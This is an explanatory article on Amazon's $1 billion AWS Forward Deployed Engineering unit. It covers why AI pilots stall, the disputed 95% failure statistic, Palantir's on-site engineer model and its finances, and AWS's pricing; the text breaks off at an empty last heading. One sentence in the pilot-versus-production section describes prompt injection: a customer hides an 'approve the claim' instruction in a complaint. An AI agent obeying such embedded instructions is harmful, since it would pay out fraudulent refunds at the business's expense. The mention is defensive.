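# The AWS Forward Deployed Engineering unit: Amazon's $1 billion plan to put AI engineers inside customer companies

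## What AWS announced, and why company AI projects stall before daily use

AWS Forward Deployed Engineering (AWS FDE) is a unit of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It sends small teams of engineers into customer companies to build AI systems and get them into daily use. Francessca Vasquez, AWS's vice president of frontier AI engineering and services, announced the unit on June 30, 2026, during the AWS Summit in Washington, D.C. Amazon committed $1 billion to it. The unit is named after the forward-deployed engineer (FDE), a vendor's engineer who works inside the customer's organisation. The software company Palantir created the role more than a decade ago.

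AWS's main business is renting processing power, storage and, increasingly, AI models to companies that do not want to buy and maintain their own servers. Fortune (2026) names Netflix, Adidas and Pfizer among the companies that run their websites and operations on AWS. According to CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers And Partners’ ‘Clear’ Path Ahead*, AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and held the largest share of the world market for cloud infrastructure, at 28%, against 20% for Microsoft and 15% for Google.

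In Amazon's announcement, Vasquez said the new unit's engineers work "agentic-first", meaning that AI agents do much of the building while people guide and check them. She also said that deployments take days instead of months, and that customers can run and extend their systems alone after the engineers leave. She aimed the offer at organisations that have finished experimenting and want AI in real business processes, particularly in regulated industries, financial services and government. The first customers she named were more varied: the Allen Institute, Cox Automotive, the NBA, the NFL, Ricoh and Southwest Airlines.

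AWS plans about 45 days for an engagement, which is one agreed piece of work for one customer. By late November the estimate had widened. In *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*, Haranas (2026) quotes AWS vice president Julia Chen as expecting systems to reach production in 45 to 90 days. That may well be fast for a large company, but it could still mean a wait of three months.

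It is also unclear what self-sufficiency would mean in practice. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports that Brian Mitchell, a director at AWS, promised customers an exit strategy, and that AWS expects its engineers to stay on for further projects. Both can be true if customers could manage alone but choose not to. An outsider would have trouble telling that choice from ordinary dependence on a supplier.

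### How many engineers

Press reports disagreed about the size of the unit and of the teams it places with customers, which AWS calls pods. In *Amazon's AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters that AWS wanted to send "five to six pods of engineers" to customers for 45 days at a time, which suggests only a handful of teams. This is almost certainly a mistake. Channel Dive and CIO Dive, which both interviewed Vasquez, reported five to six engineers per pod, and Quartz added that each client hosts one pod. Six pods of six engineers would employ only 36 people, which is surprisingly few for a $1 billion commitment.

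The total number of engineers is less clear. Amazon's page on the summit advertises "thousands of expert engineers", and The Next Web's *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (2026) took this to mean thousands from the start. Constellation Research reported that AWS would start with hundreds and then hire more. Bensinger reported that AWS planned to have thousands but would not be specific, and that it would fill the posts partly from outside and partly by moving its own staff, which is consistent with both accounts. AWS most likely had hundreds of engineers at launch and a target of thousands, with no public date for reaching it. The difference affects how many customers AWS can serve, since 300 engineers would make 50 to 60 pods at any one time, compared with 500 to 600 pods for 3,000 engineers.

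### From a 2017 lab to a business unit

AWS had been doing this kind of work for years. Vasquez told Channel Dive that the company set up a machine learning lab in 2017, which grew into the Generative AI Innovation Center in 2023. By Amazon's count, the center's engineers worked on thousands of customer solutions, including a factory-floor assistant for the manufacturer Jabil and a system that resolves drivers' support problems at Lyft. Taimur Rashid, a managing director in Vasquez's organisation, told CRN in August 2026, when asked about the new unit, "We've already been doing this for the past three years".

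The changes in June 2026 were mostly to organisation and funding. AWS moved the Innovation Center's team into the new unit and committed the $1 billion to it. Vasquez told CNBC, Quartz reported, that AWS had long had the capabilities but had never put everybody into one business unit with a common way of deploying. The unit stayed inside AWS, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had just set up separate companies for similar work.

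Vasquez also told Dotson (2026), in *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*, that the aim was now "a true business workflow end-to-end" instead of single use cases. Handling a customer's complaint from its arrival to the refund, for example, is a workflow, and it is much harder to automate than a single use case such as summarising complaints.

### What separates a pilot from production

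An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, tools and data to plan and carry out several steps of a task. When a customer asks for a refund, a chatbot can draft a reply, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the returns policy, issue the refund and write to the customer.

Suppose an online shop wants such an agent and begins with a limited trial, or pilot. Two employees give the agent 50 old complaints and a copy of the returns policy. It decides 45 of the complaints correctly and the managers like the demonstration, but the shop has not paid out any money based on those decisions. A system in production does real work every day, and the trial lacked most of what the shop needs for that.

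The agent needs live data. Orders may sit in one system, payments in another and the courier's records in a third, and these records may conflict about whether a parcel was returned. The agent also needs its own permissions. It might pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, pass larger ones to a person, and have no access to staff records. Security is a separate problem, because the agent reads text written by strangers. A dishonest customer can include an instruction to approve the claim in a complaint, and AI models do not reliably distinguish such instructions from the shop's own.

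The shop also has to test the agent, because small error rates compound over several steps. If the agent takes five steps per refund, gets each one right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole refund right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). In the trial, that meant five mistakes, which somebody corrected by hand. At 1,000 complaints a day, it means roughly 100 wrong decisions, some of which nobody will notice until the accounts fail to balance. The shop therefore has to record what the agent did and why, and raise an alarm when refunds suddenly double.

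Somebody also has to answer for the system's mistakes, pay its running costs and update it when the returns policy changes. Many companies have not decided who will do this. In Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, 40% said their companies let AI carry out decisions or actions without human approval to at least a moderate degree, and 23% said it was unclear who was accountable for a bad outcome.

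*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how developers handle these problems in working agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners covering 86 further systems in pilot or production. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, and they usually responded by limiting what the agent could do without a person. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge its output. Several teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and colleagues can catch them. Under this approach, the refund agent would spend its first months proposing decisions to the shop's service staff.

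Pan and colleagues also found a problem that a short trial would not reveal. Teams tune their instructions and tests to how one particular model behaves, and switching to a newer, better model can break the resulting system, so some teams keep old models running beside new ones.

The researchers gathered their data between April and November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and the ten-step limit has probably loosened since. They also studied systems already in use, with no comparison group of abandoned pilots, so they could describe what the teams behind those systems did but not prove that the same habits would have saved the abandoned projects.

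AWS's own diagnosis is consistent with this. Mitchell told Constellation Research that projects break at the "last mile", and that the difficulty lies more in integration, governance and operations than in the model. Vasquez argued to Channel Dive that pilots fail when nobody has tied them to a real business workflow. *AWS re:Invent 2026* (Millward, 2026) quotes Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, as saying in December 2026 that customers who had been "just shoving" agents into existing processes got some results, but not dramatically better ones, and should redesign those processes from scratch. All three have a service to sell, and White's advice is also the hardest to reconcile with a 45-day engagement, since redesigning how a company handles refunds usually takes longer than connecting an agent to the existing process.

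### The 95% figure

The most famous statistic in this debate is that 95% of company AI pilots fail. Channel Dive repeated it in its report on the AWS launch as the problem that forward-deployed engineers exist to solve. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025), a report from NANDA, a project with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

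The 95% comes from a chart showing how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI tool. The first three columns below give the chart's figures as shares of organisations, and the last column divides successes by pilots.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
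| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

Only 5% of organisations had succeeded with a custom tool, but 80% had never piloted one. Among those that had, about a quarter succeeded, as Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, pointed out. Challapally and colleagues reported a 95% failure rate because they counted organisations that had never run a pilot as failures. For chatbots, their report correctly gives the success rate per pilot, which was about 83%.

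The definition of success is no firmer. Under the chart, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives "have remarked" that it caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and states that returns were measured six months after the pilot. The executive summary describes the same 5% as tools that "reached production", and elsewhere says that 95% of organisations got "zero return". A refund agent that works every day and saves a shop a little money is in production and has a return above zero, yet it could easily miss the standard under the chart. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School made much the same objection within days of publication. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes him as finding no further support for the 95%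 anywhere in the document, and as asking the project to release its data or retract.

The 5% figure may also rest on a small sample. Fortune (2025), whose August 18 article made the number famous, described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, far more than the report itself lists. If the 5% is based on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks likely, it represents two or three organisations. For three successes in 52, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to about 16%. Wiblin's correction has the same weakness, because it relies on a quarter of about ten organisations (20% of 52). Challapally and colleagues called the figures only "directionally accurate" and warned that six months may be too short to judge a complex system.

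Wiblin also objected that all four people behind the report work on AI agents, and that the report recommends agent frameworks, including NANDA, as the solution. That is a reason to want better data than the report offers, though it does not make the findings false.

Another of the report's findings would favor AWS, but it would be unwise to cite it as evidence that hiring outside engineers works. The report gives deployment rates of about 67% for projects with outside partners and about 33% for projects that companies built alone. It includes the caveat that companies that bring in partners may differ from the others in skill or appetite for risk. The figures may also not be success rates at all. They add up to 100%, and the report's own table labels them as percentages "of Deployments", which would make them each route's share of finished projects. Both are also higher than the 25% success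 rate for custom tools in the chart, which would be impossible if all three figures used the same sample and the same definition of success.

### What the 2026 surveys add

Larger surveys have appeared since, but none measures what the 95% was supposed to measure. Deloitte (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025. A quarter said their companies had moved at least 40% of their AI pilots into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. A September 2026 headline in The News International, *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), misstates this result and makes it look much worse. The 25% is a share of companies, not pilots, and it would have been zero if every company had moved exactly 39% of its pilots into production.

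Still, three quarters of those leaders were below the 40% mark, so stalled pilots are common even if nobody knows the rate. An older figure from the data company S&P Global, cited in a second Fortune article on the NANDA report (2025), showed that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's report on the most recent large survey, covers 1,719 people questioned in May and June 2026, just before the AWS launch. Among organisations that use AI, 22% were experimenting, 34% were running pilots and 44% had begun to scale AI across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. At companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in some part of the business, up from 27%, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%.

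The surveys reflect managers' opinions of their own companies, and both Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice on AI. Allowing for this, the results support a milder version of what AWS and its rivals claim. More than half of the companies that use AI have not got past trials, but that share is falling, and large companies are moving quickly. Some of them may also want less outside help than AWS hopes. Van der Veken, a senior partner at McKinsey, said that leaders who used to assume AI was beyond their own technology teams now ask what those teams need to build it themselves.

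Although more companies were scaling AI, the share of respondents who saw any effect on their company's operating profit stayed at about 37%. Vasquez told Reuters that AWS would judge the new unit by how quickly customers develop a product or learn new skills with its help, but a customer could do both quickly without earning more.

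## The Palantir model that AWS adopted

Palantir began in 2003 with software for American counterterrorism, but its founders did not know any spies. According to shivanathd's *The Difference Between a Forward Deployed Engineer and a Consultant*, they built a demo, showed it to a prospective user, changed it and started again. Many start-ups begin this way and then sell everyone the same finished product, but Palantir could not, because intelligence agencies revealed little about their work and each needed something slightly different. The company therefore built a platform, meaning general software that engineers can adapt to many purposes, and put its own engineers inside the agencies to adapt it.

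Palantir at first saw these postings as an unavoidable nuisance. Shyam Sankar, an early employee who later became chief technology officer, thought they were the best way to find out what the product should be. This account comes from Summify's *The FDE Playbook for AI Startups with Bob McGrew* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview with McGrew, another early Palantir executive. The essay by shivanathd also relies on McGrew, so both accounts depend largely on his memory.

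First Round Review's *So You Want to Hire a Forward Deployed Engineer* traces the role back nearly two decades, but the title dates from 2011, when Palantir renamed its solutions and integration engineers, according to Hollands (2026) in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Those jobs carry little prestige in most software companies. The military-sounding title raised the engineers' standing and helped Palantir recruit good engineers who might otherwise have avoided working with customers.

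Two kinds of staff shared the work. Echo staff were analysts who knew the customer's field, often because they had served in the military or worked in healthcare. They managed the customer relationship and chose which problem to solve. Delta staff, whose name alludes to the US Army's Delta Force, were software engineers who quickly built a working prototype that they expected to throw away. McGrew advised hiring "rebels" as Echo staff, people who knew the field and thought its current methods inadequate. Without them, the Delta engineers could easily build something impressive that nobody at the customer needed.

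The engineers often had no background in the customer's field and learned on site. Shilpa Balaji, who led recruitment of forward-deployed engineers at Palantir, told First Round Review that most were recent graduates and that she avoided people who had spent more than ten years at a big technology company. In Lenny's Newsletter's *How Palantir built the ultimate founder factory*, Nabeel Qureshi, who did the job for nearly eight years, attributes much of Palantir's success to engineers spending four or five days a week at the customer.

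### From one customer's problem to a product

Once inside, an engineer solves one customer's problem in the simplest way that works, which McGrew calls a gravel road. The engineer then takes the solution to the central product team, which finds out who else has the same problem. Engineers from those accounts help design a general version, the paved highway, and the product team adds it to the platform. At the next customer, engineers start from the general version and work on whatever it does not yet cover.

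Palantir kept its field and product development groups close by rotating engineers between them. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020), filed before its shares began trading publicly, the company described this rotation and told investors that engineers in the field were effectively an arm of its research. Vinoo Ganesh, a former Palantir engineer, created one such rotation, Project Frontline, and reports that about 350 engineers passed through it. AI Engineer's *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Kepler* (2026) is a written version of the 2026 conference talk in which he described the project.

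A general version also needs a common vocabulary. At one logistics company in Ganesh's talk, the same thing was a "customer" to the sales team, a "client" to operations, a "billing entity" to finance and an "org ID" to the developers. Software that joined their records without knowing this would break. Palantir addressed this with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things a business deals with and how they relate. The ontology consists only of objects, their properties and the links between them, so Palantir could use it to describe a person, a ship or a money transfer without building a separate product for each.

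Another of Ganesh's cases shows how the method differs from ordinary consulting. The vice president of operations at a shipping and dispatch company supplied a 47-page specification for a dashboard with 14 metrics. The team estimated three months of development, then spent four months discussing the scope. An engineer who happened to be in the area dropped in and asked what the vice president did first with the information on Monday mornings. The vice president checked for late trucks and called dispatch. The team solved the problem in four hours by building an alert for late trucks.

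A conventional contractor would probably have built the dashboard. Cagan's *Forward Deployed Engineers* uses the consulting firm Accenture as an example. The client writes the specification, the two sides agree a price, and Accenture builds what the client requested. Accenture cannot promise a result, because the client has already dictated the solution. But a good consultant could also have asked the question about Monday morning. The more lasting difference is what happens to the alert afterwards.

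Suppose a sturdier version of it takes 20 days of an engineer's time. A consultancy that builds it afresh for ten customers spends 200 days. A product company spends 20 days at the first customer, another 40 turning the alert into a feature that can watch any kind of record, and two days setting it up at each of the other nine, for a total of 78. With only three customers, the general version takes longer (64 days against 60), but it saves time from the fourth customer on. These numbers are invented, but they show why a vendor has to refuse some requests, or at least refuse to generalise them, since the extra 40 days are wasted if only one customer ever wants the feature.

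Ganesh also gave an example of a fix that was never built into the product. A customer needed to manage how long it kept its data, so he wrote a quick, temporary script. Twelve months later the script had spread across several deployments within the customer's organisation of almost 100,000 people, and his team went on supporting it for years. The customer had what it wanted, so customer satisfaction would not have revealed the problem. Cagan warns that a company with only forward-deployed engineers would soon have thousands of large custom systems to maintain indefinitely.

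Designing a product without studying its users is no safer. Palantir engineers designed a storage system called Phoenix without studying the financial customers whose transactions it would hold. Some real records had a blank date, which the software treated as January 1, 1970, the day many computers count time from. The system then tried to create a separate compartment for every ten minutes between that day and 2013, about 2.3 million in all. Ganesh recalls that it needed 14 terabytes of memory just to start.

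Not everyone who worked at Palantir remembers field work feeding so neatly into the product. Balaji described three or four engineers who built something by hand to win an energy customer, with no thought for the company's product plans, and said that some of the most successful projects had nothing to do with the core product. Palantir's financial accounts are a better test of the model, because most of this history comes from people with a reason to present it favorably, including Ganesh and Balaji, who are now building similar teams at other companies.

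### What the model cost and earned

Palantir sorted its customers into three phases, which it called Acquire, Expand and Scale. It judged each phase by contribution margin, the percentage of revenue left after the costs of delivering and selling the software, excluding stock-based compensation. The last two columns of the table show the 2019 customers' results in the first half of 2020.

| Phase at the end of 2019 | Definition | 2019 revenue | 2019 contribution | Revenue, first half of 2020 | Contribution, first half of 2020 |
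|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Under $100,000 of revenue in the year | $0.6 million | Loss of $65.4 million | $18.8 million | Loss of $13.9 million |
| Expand | Over $100,000, at a loss | $176.3 million | −43% | $160.5 million | 35% |
| Scale | Over $100,000, at a profit | $565.7 million | 55% | $296.3 million | 68% |

In the Acquire phase, Palantir ran pilots, generally at its own expense and with no guarantee of a return. It lost more than $100 on them for every dollar they brought in. Over the following six months, a quarter of these customers produced 65% of the revenue from the group.

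Palantir defined Expand customers as those it lost money on and Scale customers as those it made money on, so the two groups' 2019 margins can't show whether customers become profitable as they mature. The 2020 figures are more informative because they follow the same customers. The Expand group's margin rose from −43% to 35% within months. Some of that rise may be chance, since customers chosen for a bad year tend to have a better one next. But the margin for the whole company also rose, from 17% in the first half of 2019 to 48% in the first half of 2020.

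Palantir credited the improvement mainly to needing fewer engineers and less time for each installation, which is what the loop should produce. The average wait before a new customer could work with its data in the software fell more than fivefold in a year, to 14 days. The company also said that customers could start building applications on data from their main business systems in "as few as 4 days", down from "as many as 45". These figures are less impressive than they look because they compare the fastest case of one year with the slowest of another.

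Contribution margin also makes the model look more profitable than it is. Euromoney's *Corporate finance* mocked it at the time as a way of ignoring a company's other running expenses. Those include research and development, which covers the central product team, so the measure counts the cost of custom work for customers but not the cost of turning that work into a general product. In 2019 Palantir had a positive contribution of $157 million, but it also spent $238 million on research and development and $254 million on administration, and gave staff $242 million in shares. Its operating loss was $576 million on revenue of $743 million.

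In *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020), the statistician Roger Peng suspected that Palantir's accounts obscured a consulting business. Palantir kept 67% of its revenue as gross profit, as a software company might, but spent nearly all of that profit on sales and marketing. Peng guessed that much of this "sales" work was finding out what the customer's problem was, how its data were organised and how to fit the software to both. He was probably right, because Palantir counted the staff who carried out pilots under sales and marketing. He concluded that Palantir could become profitable only if the cost of winning each new customer fell a lot.

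Palantir is now very profitable. Its revenue rose 96% to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026). That is more than three times its revenue for all of 2019. Net earnings were $1.128 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Palantir Technologies Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026), or about 49% of revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir Q3 2026* (2026) puts adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay, at $1.43 billion. That is a margin of about 62%, up from the 51% reported a year earlier in Webull's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

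Much of the growth came from American companies. Revenue from them rose 148% to $984 million, according to the results release that accompanies 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and passed revenue from the US government for the first time. These figures don't separate the effect of the field engineers from that of the general rush to buy AI. Total contract value grew only 6%, as 24/7 Wall St. pointed out, so revenue may not keep doubling.

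Palantir's accounts are good evidence that a company can start with expensive on-site engineers and end up with software margins. They are weaker evidence that other companies can do the same, because Palantir took well over a decade and there are no quarterly results from competitors that tried something similar and ran out of money.

### How Palantir changed its own model

Palantir has somewhat changed the model that AWS and others are copying. It began hiring dedicated salespeople in late 2018. Ganesh distinguishes the early engineers, who had to discover what the product should be, from a later generation who connect a customer's data to an existing product and help sell it.

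The first engagement has also become smaller. *The Palantirization of everything* (Andrusko, 2026), another a16z essay, quotes a report by the research firm Everest on how Palantir's contracts now begin. The customer might first pay for a short hands-on introduction to the software, called a bootcamp, and a limited number of licences. If this proves useful, Palantir adds more uses and more of the customer's data, and revenue gradually shifts from services towards software subscriptions. Palantir will still pay for its own engineers' time at the start to win an important customer.

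Palantir's use of AI agents for deployment work is harder to assess. On the company's third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Sankar described internal productivity gains, at a time when Palantir was promoting its own AI development tools. Faster programming at headquarters does not show that an agent can do a forward-deployed engineer's job. Palantir is still hiring people for that job. Fortune (2026) counted around four dozen open forward-deployed positions in September, and one advertisement compared the responsibilities to those of a start-up's chief technology officer.

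Qureshi, a former Palantir employee, expects AI to change the economics of the model more than the job itself. He argues that AI tools let less technical staff build custom systems that once required senior engineers, so the model could work for contracts of $250,000 instead of $5 million. This is only his estimate, but AWS's plan depends on it being roughly right. If agents do much of the building, a vendor can afford to send engineers to customers whose contracts would have been too small to justify a Palantir team in 2013.

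### AWS against the original

The most obvious difference from Palantir's model is the planned length of stay. AWS plans 45 days per engagement, while Palantir's engineers often stayed for months. By McGrew's account, a new Palantir customer could take a year or more to become profitable. Palantir's twenty largest customers in 2019 had been with it for 6.6 years on average. Short stays can still work, and the truck alert took only four hours. But the team had first spent four months discussing the wrong project, and it found the right one through a chance visit. If nobody has identified the right problem before a pod arrives, 45 days will leave less time to find it by chance.

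At Palantir, the Echo analyst was the person who understood the customer's business. When AWS launched its unit, Constellation Research questioned whether its engineers would understand both the business and the technology, as Palantir's had. Brian Mitchell, the AWS director, gave a thin answer for a unit aimed at banks, hospitals and governments. He said that the programme would have domain knowledge, that AWS was still working through the details, and that partner firms would bring expertise in particular industries.

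Palantir hired many new graduates, so it would be unfair to fault AWS's engineers for lacking a background in insurance or medicine. But Palantir also employed people who had that background. AWS could bring in such people through its partners, though what they learn about insurance claims may then stay with the partner, which could use it on a rival's cloud.

Ray Wang, the chief executive of Constellation Research, is also mainly concerned with whether customer work feeds back into the product. "I'm tired of looking at fake FDEs," he said in his firm's report on the AWS launch, referring to the whole market, in which many companies had given the title to people who sell software or keep customers happy. He thinks a real forward-deployed engineer builds the product while solving the customer's problem. He compared the real ones to the consultants of the 1990s and credited them with IQs of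 160 to 180, a range almost nobody reaches. Whether the work changes the product is a more useful test, and Balaji applies a similar one. She considers setting up and configuring a product for a customer valuable, but not forward-deployed engineering.

Mitchell described AWS's engineers as an extension of its core engineering, not a separate consulting unit. Andrusko considers this arrangement essential, because engineers in a separate services department lose their connection to the people who build the product. But the engineers also need the authority to change the product, which Mitchell's description doesn't cover. Palantir's engineers in 2013 were working on a product that barely existed, whereas AWS runs established services that many customers depend on, so its managers are unlikely to let a pod rewrite one for a single customer. A pod could more realistically contribute connectors,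 tests and templates for the next pod, or send a request to the team that owns the service. A list of AWS features that began at a customer's site would be better evidence of the engineers' influence on the product than an organisation chart.

The two companies also start from different kinds of platform. Foundry, Palantir's main product for companies, imposes one way of organising a customer's data, and engineers build everything on top of that. AWS sells a large collection of services that customers combine as they like. This suits customers with their own engineers and preferences, but two pods could solve the same problem with different services, leaving the product team little to generalise. AWS seems to recognise this risk, since Mitchell said it intends to include a semantic layer, a shared record of what a company's data mean, in almost all of its engagements.

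AWS prices this work more like Palantir than like a consultancy. It charges fixed prices tied to outcomes instead of billing by the hour. Palantir, after its cheap or free pilots, set prices mainly by the value it expected its software to produce. Either way, the vendor loses money if the work takes longer than planned, so it has a reason to reuse what it built before. Palantir made more money later, from multi-year contracts. AWS can hope for similar long-term revenue from the cloud services that a finished system uses.

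### Which companies can copy it

Andrusko doubts that many companies can repeat what Palantir did. His essay warns that start-ups calling themselves "Palantir, but for X" copy its use of on-site engineers without building the platform underneath, so each new customer needs about as much custom work as the last. Investors may value such a company like a software business for a while, but he sees it as a consulting business, "Accenture for X", with a better-looking interface.

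He suggests asking how much is at stake in the problem, whether the company sells to a few large customers or thousands of small ones, how similar those customers are, and how much regulation and messy data they deal with. AWS does well on most of these questions. It can choose large customers, and the regulated industries it is targeting have plenty of messy data and expensive problems. It does worst on similarity, because its first customers ranged from a research institute to an airline and two sports leagues, and a feature built for one may be of little use to the others.

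Other practitioners see variety as a reason to use forward-deployed engineers. James Honsa, who built a similar team at the contract-software company Ironclad, told First Round Review that the role makes most sense when a product has many different uses. Ironclad's first 50 customers included beauty brands and baseball teams, whose contracts covered very different subjects. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because all of these customers needed to draft, approve and store contracts, and a product team could generalise that. AWS would need to find similar shared needs in work as different as airline operations and football statistics. Permissions, testing and data connections are plausible candidates, and they are also where pilot projects tend to stall.

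Money is less of an obstacle for Amazon than for the start-ups Andrusko has in mind. He says patient, long-term funding helped make Palantir possible, and AWS takes in $1 billion in little more than two days. Staff may be harder to find. AWS wants thousands of people for deployment alone, while Palantir had 929 engineers and other technical employees at the end of 2019, sixteen years after its founding, including those who built its platform. Andrusko warns that companies in a hurry relabel their pre-sales engineers as forward deployed engineers, but some of the staff AWS moved into the unit had already done deployment work for years at its Innovation Center.

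Cagan is more optimistic about imitators. He thinks companies can benefit from sending engineers to customers without adopting Palantir's platform strategy, if each engineer visits several customers and looks for a single product that would serve them all. AWS's short engagements could help with this. An engineer who changes customers every 45 days would see up to eight in a year, while one at Palantir might have seen one or two.

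Andrusko tells a product company from a consultancy by asking founders how many months of engineering a new customer needs before its first system goes into production, and whether an established account needs less work by the third year. Before it made a profit, Palantir could show that its set-up time had fallen. AWS's unit is too new to answer the second question, but it could start answering the first by publishing how many engineer-days its pods spent on their first ten engagements and their next ten.

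## What the $1 billion pays for and how AWS earns it back

Palantir lost heavily on its newest customers before its model paid off. AWS can afford similar losses without outside investors. Quartz reported that the whole $1 billion comes from Amazon's own balance sheet, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic brought in outside money for their deployment companies. But Amazon also raised $82 billion of long-term debt in the year to June, according to the cash flow statement in its second-quarter results release (2026).

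According to Constellation Research, the money will pay for engineers, market development funds, investments in cash and credits, and allocations to partners. Market development funds usually help partner firms find and win customers. Credits are vouchers for AWS services and cost AWS less than their face value. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reported that AWS earned $17.77 billion of operating income on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 38.6%. A $100,000 credit therefore costs AWS about $61,000 to honour if the services behind it earn the average margin. This means the commitment costs Amazon less if AWS gives out more of the $1 billion as credits.

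AWS will spend only part of the money on its own engineers. Channel Dive reported at the launch that some of it would train partners, and in late November Julia Chen told Haranas that it also covers projects that partners deliver alone or jointly with AWS. AWS has not disclosed how it divides the sum, how many years it will take to spend it, what it charges customers, or whether the sum includes the salaries of staff who moved over from the Generative AI Innovation Center. Amazon was already paying those people, so if the sum includes their salaries, the new spending is less than $1 billion. Bensinger described the $1 billion as an initial commitment, so Amazon may add to it.

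Amazon announced an unrelated $1 billion programme at the same summit. Its summit page describes the programme as credits to help American intelligence agencies move to AWS.

### How long the money would last

At the third-quarter rate, AWS earns $1 billion of operating income in a little over five days. Amazon's capital spending, which pays for data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment, was $75.9 billion in the same quarter, according to Bao (2026), who covered the earnings call for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. That is about $1 billion every 29 hours. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects capital spending to reach $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025.

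The comparison is slightly unfair because Amazon spreads the cost of a server over several years, while an engineer's salary reduces profit immediately. Even so, spending all $1 billion in one year would lower AWS's operating income by only about 1.4%.

The $1 billion looks less generous as a payroll budget. A reasonable assumption is that an experienced engineer costs AWS $400,000 a year. Exponent's *AWS Forward Deployed Engineer jobs* (2026) cites a July Amazon job posting with a base salary of $168,000 to $262,000, plus a signing bonus and shares. AWS also has to pay for benefits, managers and a lot of travel.

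At that cost, $1 billion would pay for 1,000 engineers for two and a half years or 3,000 for ten months. If only half of the money went to engineers, it would last 15 months with 1,000 engineers and five months with 3,000. A unit with thousands of engineers would therefore need income fairly soon, unless Amazon adds money or pays much of the staff from other budgets.

### Who pays when a project runs late

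AWS describes its prices as fixed and tied to outcomes, but its public statements don't make clear whether the amount a customer pays depends on the outcome.

A vendor might quote the online shop $350,000 for 45 days of work on an agent that handles refunds. If the vendor bills by the hour and the work takes 90 days, the shop pays $700,000. With a fixed price for a working system, it still pays $350,000. With a fee that depends on the outcome, it pays only if the agent meets an agreed target, such as settling 60% of refunds correctly without an employee's help. The table shows what the shop would pay in each case.

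| Contract | 45 days, target met | 90 days, target met | 45 days, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly billing | $350,000 | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| Fixed price for a working system | $350,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Fee only if the target is met | $350,000 | $350,000 | Nothing |

A pod of 5.5 people, the middle of AWS's range, would cost about $271,000 for 45 days (5.5 × $400,000 × 45/365). Under either of the last two contracts, AWS would make $79,000 if the job finished on time and lose about $192,000 if it took twice as long. The longer job is plausible, since Chen's estimate runs to 90 days.

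Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* argues for outcome pricing. When a provider's pay depends on the outcome, it takes on the risk of fitting the new system into the customer's existing ones, which customers have traditionally carried alone. This is correct, but it is unclear how far it applies to AWS. Amazon's announcement describes deployments as "structured around shared goals and business results", but AWS could do that and still charge the full fee when a project falls short. AWS has published no standard definition of an outcome and no terms for a missed one, so it might keep working for free, return part of the fee or keep all of it.

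Success would be hard to define even with goodwill on both sides. AWS should not earn a bonus if complaints fall by a third because the shop changed couriers, or be held responsible if the agent is ready but the shop's lawyers take three months to approve it. The shop probably cares most about higher profit, but that takes a long time to measure and has many other causes. A 45-day contract is more likely to use a measure of the system itself, such as the date it goes live or the share of refunds it handles. AWS also has an incentive to agree to an easy target and keep the scope narrow, so a careful customer would settle the tests before work begins.

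AWS (2025) has itself argued for more flexible billing, on the grounds that complexity and uncertainty make services work hard to scope and price in advance. It made this argument when it introduced a payment option on AWS Marketplace, its online store for software and services, that lets sellers bill as they deliver, up to a cap. Some other vendors of forward-deployed engineers on the Marketplace avoid a fixed price per project. Sayari, which sells compliance and investigation software, bills by the hour with a minimum of 160 hours, and Clearscale, a consulting firm, charges a flat monthly fee. AWS can more easily accept the risk of an overrun because it keeps earning money from the finished system.

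### What one engagement has to bring in

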